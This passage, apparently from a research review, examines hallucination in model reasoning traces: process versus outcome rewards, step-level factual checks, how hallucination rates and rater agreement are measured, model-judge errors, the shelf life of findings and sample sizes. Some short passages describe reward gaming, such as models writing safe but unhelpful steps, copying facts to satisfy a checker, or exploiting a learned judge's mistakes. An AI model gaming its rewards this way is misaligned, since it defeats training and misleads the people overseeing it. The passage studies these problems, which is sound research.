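| Final answers | Outcome model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | Process model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
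| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then process model's scores | Process model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

In the first two rows, final-answer error was nearly the same, at 23.5% for the model trained on final answers and 22.3% for the model trained on human solutions. But the model trained on final answers had a wrong step in 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for the other. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on final answers worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave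 the right answer, 12.

The paper's summary reports a trace error of 3.8% for the best process-based method and gives 12.4% as the lowest for training directly on final answers. Both systems also used a reward model to pick their answers. However, 12.4% is the lowest only among models that were never trained to imitate human solutions. A model trained first to imitate them and then on final answers reached 3.7%.

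The raters often disagreed about which traces to reject. They gave the same verdict on 87% of traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34, because two raters who accept nearly everything will usually agree by chance. The lower end of each range counts only the traces that both raters rejected, and the upper end counts those that either rejected. The ranges for the 12.4% and 3.8% systems overlap. Both raters rejected about four of 200 traces from the first system and one of 200 from the second, too few to separate the systems. At least one rater rejected about 46 and 14. The outcome-based system looks worse either way, but the size of the gap depends on how strict the rating is. Some rejections were also doubtful. Uesato and colleagues consider one of the five rejected traces they print correct apart from a blank line.

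### Why outcome labels improved the steps

Training against the scores of the outcome reward model, which was itself trained without step labels, reduced trace error to 5.5%, or to 3.4% for a model first trained to imitate human solutions. With 200 traces per system, the differences among the systems between 3.4% and 5.5% could be due to chance. In this experiment, human labels on individual steps added little once a reward model was in use.

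Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Bad steps in maths usually lead to wrong answers, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to check steps because this is easier for it than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given.

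They warn that this may not hold in other subjects. In the magazine question, for example, the false date 1850 does not change the answer, so training a reward model on outcomes does not train it to penalize that error.

Better traces also made it easier to decide when to abstain. One system trained on human solutions declined to answer the 30% of problems on which the process reward model gave its chosen answer the lowest scores. This reduced its final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, a fivefold drop. For the model trained only on final answers, the same rule with an outcome reward model cut errors about threefold.

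Choosing the best of 96 candidates for each step, instead of choosing among finished traces, raised final-answer error by about one point with the process model and three with the outcome model. In many of the failures, none of the candidates was a valid next step, and often all 96 contained the same mistake, so even a reliable score could not have picked out a correct step.

### Where the 14% comes from

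Uesato and colleagues describe their best result as a reduction in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. They list the 14.0% for PaLM-540B with prompting alone and credit it to the papers by Wei and Wang. The final-answer error listed beside it, 25.6%, matches the 74.4% accuracy that Wang and colleagues got by voting.

The 14% trace error probably comes from an appendix in which Wei and colleagues describe 7 of 50 traces with correct answers as imperfect. But LaMDA 137B generated those traces, not PaLM, and they attributed only one or two of the seven to wrong reasoning. The others had minor flaws, such as a true but irrelevant sentence or a step missing from an equation. One trace gave each of two houses 6 windows, then 8, then 12, before reaching the correct total of 20, and a strict rater might well reject it. The 14% is a poor baseline because it appears to come from another model and a looser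 definition of error. It is also unrelated to the 14% in the ReAct study, which is the share of correct chain-of-thought answers on HotpotQA that had hallucinated traces.

### More labels and harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more human labels, covering about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. They used these labels to train a process reward model, starting from the base version of GPT-4. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so one step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 99% and one at 20% give a score of about 18%.

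The reward model picked one solution from many written by a separate model, which was not trained on the feedback. The process reward model's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from science and maths exams too recent to be in the training data, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison in which smaller reward models were all trained on the same solutions. The large process reward model supplied labels in place of humans. The small models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Labels that marked a whole solution as right or wrong worked better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer, probably because the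 large model rejected solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the weaker effect in the 2022 study mainly to the amount of data. In their own results, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. This fits the 2022 study, where Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions but trained the outcome reward model on roughly 680,000 traces (96 for each of 7,118 training problems). However, Lightman and colleagues scored only final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through a false step counted as a success. Their results therefore do not show how far step labels reduce trace error.

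That omission matters a great deal on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the first error in solutions written by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. The team sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers.

| Problems | Right answers checked | With at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
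| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model, possibly because a model can often guess the answer to an Olympiad problem from a few small cases and then write an argument that does not prove it. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error, so some of these traces have gaps rather than false statements. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed on where the first error was. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on the same problems.

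Earlier counts by hand had also found incorrect reasoning behind right answers. Kojima and colleagues found it in 22% of 50 right answers to multiple-choice CommonsenseQA questions, often because the model had named several options and the first happened to be correct. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) found that GPT-4's reasoning was wrong on 28% of the 27 hard problems it answered correctly. The low rates on GSM8K, the dataset used in the 2022 comparison, are therefore not typical.

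### Rewards for factual steps

Maths problems contain most of the facts they need, but to reward factual steps in other subjects, developers need something to check them against. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), used Wikipedia passages. A checking model, HHEM-2.1, scored each sentence of a trace +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. If a trace reached the right answer but contained a contradicted sentence, the method reversed the sign of the advantage for that sentence alone. For example, if a passage gave the date as 1844 and a trace said 1850 but still reached the right answer, training would make the answer more likely and the date 1850 less likely.

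Li and Ng also give a theoretical argument against scoring only answers. If a model has a low probability *p* of answering correctly, most attempts get no reward, and the noise in the training signal is about √((1 − p)/p) times the signal's average size. At *p* = 1%, the noise is about ten times the average signal. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero and it learns nothing from answer scores, but it can still learn from scores on individual sentences.

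Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. These gains are large, but the baseline is a model with no such training. The HaluEval task was to pick the true answer from two candidates, so the model started at about the level of guessing. Li and Ng also found that their method did better throughout training than GRPO that rewarded only answers, and produced more factual steps. However, a model trained to satisfy a checker should score well with that checker, so independent labels on the steps would be stronger evidence.

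*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* reran both methods on newer models with the same data and added a third, which needs no outside evidence. The model in training checks each step against its other traces for the same question and judges whether they agree with that step. Traces with right answers count four times as much as those with wrong ones. The method then raises or lowers the weight of each step by at most 20%. For example, if most traces date *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844, a step that dates it to 1850 loses weight. But that step gains weight if the model has firmly learned the false date, because the other traces will agree with it.

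This table averages the scores on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA:

| Average score (%) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| Rewards for answers only | 26.8 | 47.4 | 44.6 |
| Steps checked against evidence | 28.0 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Steps checked against other traces | 28.1 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

Adding step rewards to answer rewards raised scores by at most 1.6 points, and checking against evidence slightly lowered one model's average. Answer rewards alone improved all three models on all three tests, which counts against the view that outcome-based training always makes models hallucinate more. However, these scores measure only final answers and could miss changes in the reasoning traces.

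The researchers also sorted the errors of Qwen3-4B-Instruct before and after training with the third method. Errors on facts the model could state correctly when asked a standalone question fell from 22.8% of all samples to 16.9%. Errors from missing knowledge changed little, from 3.8% to 3.2%, as expected from a method that adds no new facts. Because the comparison is with the untrained model, ordinary answer rewards may account for part of the drop. Each training step also took over 40% longer than with GRPO.

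*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) studies small reasoning models that answer from a supplied text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that the text supported on 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. Some of those sentences were just transitions, and 39.1% of traces had no unsupported steps among those that mattered for the answer.

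To test whether the false steps mattered, the team took some from cases where the original answer was right and had GPT-5.2 turn them into new questions. The small model failed 59.5% of these. That figure overstates the danger, because the team wrote five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, it shows that a false step that did no harm on one question can reflect a misreading that causes a wrong answer on another.

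The training method uses HHEM-2.1 to find the first unsupported sentence, cuts the trace just before it, and has the model continue from there. The original and new traces share a beginning, so a difference in their rewards can be attributed to what came after the cut. The method also scores each sentence when the final answer is right. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's averages over five question sets. Accuracy here means word overlap with the answer key.

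| Training | Answers the text supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Rewards for answers only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| Li and Ng's method | 69.5% | 54.2% |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 62.3% |

### Different rewards, different errors

Outcome and process rewards lead to different errors. In the 2022 maths study, both kinds of training produced about the same number of wrong answers, but outcome-based training produced more right answers with wrong steps. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only answers made them better supported but less accurate. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from longer answers, which lose points for extra words. The researchers also report that this training made the traces less faithful to the text. By contrast, Li and Ng's step rewards improved accuracy more than support.

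A model rewarded for each step can write safe steps that don't help solve the problem. Lightman and colleagues saw such steps in an early phase of their labelling, when people rated several candidates for each next step and the solution continued from a randomly selected acceptable one. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made little progress. Similarly, a model rewarded for supported sentences could copy facts from the passage without answering the question. Nie and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this kind of gaming.

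### Who labels the steps?

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most recent methods use models, whose labels contain errors. In the self-consistency method, Qwen3-4B-Base's judgements matched GPT-4.1's in 74.8% of cases, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's matched in 84.6%. About a quarter of the contradictions they reported were not contradictions according to GPT-4.1, so training sometimes penalised a sound step. These figures are only a rough guide to the models' accuracy, because GPT-4.1 can be wrong too.

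Another way to avoid human labels is to estimate how often a step leads to the right final answer, but this would also reward the 1850 step. Zheng and colleagues tested Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on such estimates. The existing process reward models they tested usually generalised poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General models prompted to criticise each step found errors better, as did a reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues.

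*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a learned judge of steps brings back a weakness that rule-based rewards had removed: a model in training can find and exploit the judge's mistakes. The paper argues for checks written as programs, which test a step against a stated rule instead of predicting whether it is right. Other researchers have used formal verification tools to label steps for training such judges.

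Proof checkers are the most complete version of this idea. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, the assumptions and earlier results by fixed rules. It catches an invalid step however plausible it looks, and no human or model has to judge the reasoning. Someone still has to translate the problem into formal language, and a mistranslation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The checker also doesn't test whether assumptions about the world are true, so it would accept 1850 as a magazine's starting date even if the magazine began in 1844.

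## How reliable are the measured hallucination rates?

Two people who measure how often a model hallucinates can get very different numbers from the same outputs, because they may divide by different totals, count different units or disagree about which statements are false. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't have this problem, since the verdict is the same no matter who runs it.

### What the rate is a share of

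Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines the other 10. Its hallucination rate could be:

- 40% of all questions (40 of 100)
- 44% of the questions it attempted (40 of 90)
- 80% of the questions it did not get right (40 of 50)

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, uses the third. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort the answers into correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstentions (*a*), and define

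hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

For a question about the heating value of coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures the share of the remaining responses that are incorrect.

The table compares four models from the test's launch in November 2025 with Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, whose scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns and the hallucination rates for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published scores. The last column leaves out partly correct answers, so its values are slightly too high.

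| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the current version, 67, but its hallucination rate is more than twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. Yet only about one in eight of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with more than half of Haiku's. A knowledgeable model misses mostly hard questions, so its hallucination rate can stay high even when it makes few errors. Fable's questions were not easier than Haiku's, since version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy.

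A low rate can also mislead, because a model can lower its rate by declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, is next at 8%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

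Readers often mistake the denominator of the hallucination rate. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those shares add up to 142%, so they can't have the same denominator. The right denominator is the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which means it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, almost the same as in the example of 100 questions.

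Converting one hallucination rate into another requires the number of abstentions, which can differ widely between models. Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined 1%. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, and a test without that instruction would probably produce more answers and more errors.

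### Answers, traces, steps and claims

A measured hallucination rate depends on whether the tester counts wrong answers, traces with at least one error, wrong steps or false claims. Before training, Nie and colleagues' small model gave unsupported answers about a third of the time, but 94% of its traces contained an unsupported sentence.

In Lu and colleagues' study of internet protocols, traces with correct answers averaged 36.8 claims, of which 0.25 were false. Fewer than 1% of the claims were false, but up to a quarter of the traces could have contained at least one false claim.

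Longer outputs are more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 18% with ten claims and 64% with fifty, although the model is equally accurate on each claim. For this reason, Yu and colleagues advise against directly comparing rates from long and short answers. In a study they give as an example, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model hallucinated more than selected counterparts in long answers, but the outputs also differed in how much detail they contained.

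The measured rate also depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. "*Arthur's Magazine* started in 1850 and *First for Women* in 1989, so *Arthur's Magazine* came first" is one faulty step out of one if the whole sentence counts as a step, but one out of three if each claim does. Yu and colleagues point out that the division can also change which type of failure there appears to be. If a labeller assumes that every step depends on the one before it, an isolated error will look as though it propagated.

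A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the questions than on the model. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a package that does not exist. The models wrote code with made-up content, or claimed to have done the impossible, 54% of the time. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. Models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but when the name was fictional and looked normal, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. Phrasing a request as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. A test made up mostly of misspellings would therefore have produced a much lower average than 54% for the same models.

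### How well people agree

Labelling a step as true or false sounds simple, but people often disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two people each mark 10 of 100 steps as wrong, and seven of those steps are the same, they agree on 94 steps. But two people who each marked 10% at random would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Of the ten steps each person marked wrong, the other person did not mark three.

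Yu and colleagues had two members of their laboratory label 48 traces containing 334 steps, without seeing each other's labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for unsupported premises, such as an invented date, 0.73 for invalid inferences, and 0.86 for whether a later step reused an error. The labellers agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in 41 of the 48 traces (85%).

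These agreement figures are respectable, and well above the 0.34 behind the wide rater ranges in Uesato and colleagues' maths study. Other teams might get lower agreement, because both raters came from the same laboratory and worked with steps that were already separated. With only 48 traces, the true agreement on first errors could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

A disagreement of this size does not always distort a comparison between two conditions. If the same person labels both and is equally strict with each, the comparison probably still shows which condition has the higher rate, even if the measured rates are wrong. Distortion is more likely when the labeller knows which condition produced a trace.

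### Errors made by model judges

Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as a model judge and checked it against human labels on 138 responses.

| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge found 42 of the 45 hallucinations and raised five false alarms among the other 93 responses. Its total of 47 is close to the true total because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. That depends on how common hallucinations are:

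measured rate = true rate × share of hallucinations caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

The same judge would report a hallucination rate of about 53% for a model whose true rate is 54%, and about 7% for a model whose true rate is 2%. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to rank weak models but too error-prone to measure how often strong models hallucinate.

Judges can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Some reasoning models used up their whole output budget without answering. The judge often labelled these blank responses as refusals, which were the desired behaviour, because it had been told that the task was impossible. The team replaced the judge's verdict with a rule that counts blanks as hallucinations. AA-Omniscience would presumably count them as abstentions, because it has a category for questions with no answer. The rule affected only 33 of 6,137 responses, but MiniMax-M3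 left 28 of its 361 prompts unanswered.

A judge from the same family as the tested model may share its factual errors, so Yu and colleagues do not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. Judges can also favour their own writing. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that this self-preference was stronger in newer models than in the original study. Replacing a judge with a newer version can therefore change a score even if the tested model has not changed. Running each new judge on a fixed set of human-labelled responses would reveal such a shift.

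### Reasoning and reliability in the same test

Accurate labels show that two rates differ, but they don't show why. Yu and colleagues looked for studies in which one specified change improved a model's reasoning and also made it less reliable about facts. A comparison counts as showing this only if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F.

ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF is the change in factual reliability. The thresholds δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, and researchers must set them in advance. With both thresholds at two points, a change that raised maths accuracy by five points and lowered factual accuracy by three would qualify if the margin of error was small enough. Everything else, including the questions and the judge, must be the same for both versions. An experiment on training must also start both versions from the same base model.

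None of the 58 reviewed sources established such an effect. The result was the same without the requirements for thresholds and statistical certainty.

Yao, Liu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of models, but the data, the rewards and the optimisation method all changed together. The study also had no separate measure of reasoning with a threshold for improvement.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues came closer by turning thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 models, but factual accuracy rose overall, and the prompts and sampling settings also differed between the two modes. In many comparisons, Zhao and colleagues changed only how long a model thought, but they measured thinking in tokens, and a model that writes more tokens has not necessarily reasoned better.

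All 58 sources failed the test because of how researchers designed and reported their studies. A study that does not measure reasoning separately cannot pass, even if the effect is real and large. Showing that the effect is absent would take matched experiments precise enough to rule out a meaningful loss of factual reliability. Yu and colleagues therefore regard the question as unresolved. Their finding counts against confident headlines that better reasoning causes more hallucination, since nobody has yet isolated reasoning as the cause.

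### Traces that nobody outside can read

When a developer hides a commercial model's reasoning traces, outside researchers can check the answer and any recorded tool calls, but they cannot measure the trace error rate. Counting unseen steps as correct would make a model look better merely because its developer disclosed less.

A summary is only a partial substitute for the full trace. Suppose a trace wrongly dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1850, compares that with the other magazine's starting date of 1989, and still names the right magazine. A summary that reads "compared the two starting dates" would be accurate but leave out the false date. If a summary contains a false claim, a reader can't tell whether the error came from the trace or the summarising.

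How much of its reasoning a model discloses can also affect its measured hallucination rate. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure affects how often models abstain, and that training models to write shorter traces can remove warning signs with little loss of accuracy. If visible errors drop after such training, the model may be reasoning better or just writing down less of its reasoning.

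Because of these limits, many step-level audits, including those by Zheng and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues, use open models. The results may not apply to the strongest commercial models, which differ in size and training.

### How long a result lasts

Queen and Zou tested their 50 findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up and fitted a trend to the size of the effect. They counted a finding as "expired" if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026.

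| Status in September 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning examined in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) no longer held, and neither did the finding that models make up references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works cited by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Turner describes the best current models' rate of fake references as at or near zero.

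Models have not necessarily stopped inventing references on every task. When Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with thinking but no search in early 2026, 28% of its claims about research papers had a reference that failed. Newer models may have improved since, but the tasks also differ. A request for a short literature review lets a model choose famous papers, while Fan and colleagues asked about obscure details. Queen and Zou classify hallucination in niche subjects and invented package names as weakened, meaning that these problems had shrunk but not disappeared. A finding can also expire on the overall trend but remain strong in a particular model.

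Publication delays add to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,864 studies that compared language models. In 2026, the median model was 531 days old (about a year and a half) at publication, and 69% of the evaluations used models at least a year old. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had faded or disappeared within 15 months of publication.

Repeating an old test exactly may be impossible because the model has been retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in papers, and 42% concerned a model with a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) took measurements in May and June 2026, and by 17 August ten of its fifteen models were no longer available. The researchers could still check many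 of their results because they had kept 293 raw outputs. Saved reasoning traces would similarly let other people relabel the steps, divide the traces differently or calculate the hallucination rate with another denominator.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a prompt or a checking method lowers a hallucination rate from 20% to 15%. Under the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With separate, independent samples of questions, each condition then needs

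n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 20% and 15%, that is 7.84 × 0.2875/0.0025, or about 900.

| Fall in the rate | Questions per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 20% to 15% | about 900 |
| 20% to 18% | about 6,000 |

The ReAct study's samples of 50 traces were large enough to distinguish 56% from 0%, but too small to reliably detect a drop of five percentage points.

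Measuring the trace error rate requires even more questions, because it is calculated only from traces with correct answers. A model that answers half the questions correctly would need about 1,800 per condition to produce 900 such traces. Judge errors also increase the number of questions needed. At the error rates that Dasu and colleagues measured, a judge would reduce the measured gap between 20% and 15% to about 4.4 points, and each condition would need about 1,300 questions instead of 900.

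Testing both conditions on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If the method removes the hallucination from 10% of the responses and introduces one in another 5%, about 470 questions are enough to detect the net fall of 5 percentage points. Counting steps instead of answers increases the effective sample size less than it seems to, because errors cluster within traces. For traces of 20 steps with a modest correlation of 0.1 between steps, a sample needs 2.9 times as many steps as it would if they were independent. A sample of 900 steps from 45 traces would therefore be far too small to detect a 5-point fall in the share of false steps.

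### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed so far isolates the effect of step-level feedback. An experiment that did so would test one model on the same questions with and without that feedback, keeping the information and compute equal.

The hard part of testing step-level feedback is giving the model the same information whether feedback is "on" or "off". In the "on" condition, a program could return a relevant passage after each step, before the model writes the next one. If the model wrote that *Arthur's Magazine* started in 1850, the program would immediately return a sentence containing "1844-1846". In the "off" condition, the model would receive the same passages at the start, with the same limit on total tokens. A third condition could supply them after the draft and allow one revision. Any difference in results would then come from when the model received the evidence.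 The program should return only passages, because a verdict such as "this step is wrong" would add information that the "off" condition lacks.

The researchers would then divide the traces into steps, after which two people would label each step without knowing which condition it came from. To hide the condition, the researchers would need to remove the passages from the transcripts and mask phrases such as "the search result shows". They would also publish the kappa for agreement between the two labellers.

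Studies would also need to count false steps separately from the later steps that reuse them, since feedback may mainly prevent reuse. Yu and colleagues propose testing this by planting supported, unsupported and false premises in traces and varying whether the model gets an independent correction. Both conditions would then start with the same mistakes, though a model may treat a planted premise differently from one it produced itself. Studies should report abstentions and right answers that became wrong, since a model could avoid false steps by writing very little.

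With 470 questions, two conditions and ten steps per trace, labellers would have to check 9,400 steps. At the pace of Fan and colleagues' human checkers, about 120 claims in ten hours, labelling each step once would take nearly 800 hours. To reduce this work, a model judge could label every step while people label only a random sample from each condition. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how often the judge was wrong and whether it was stricter with one condition. The experiment also needs access to the tested model's full trace, which requires either an open model or a commercial developer's cooperation.
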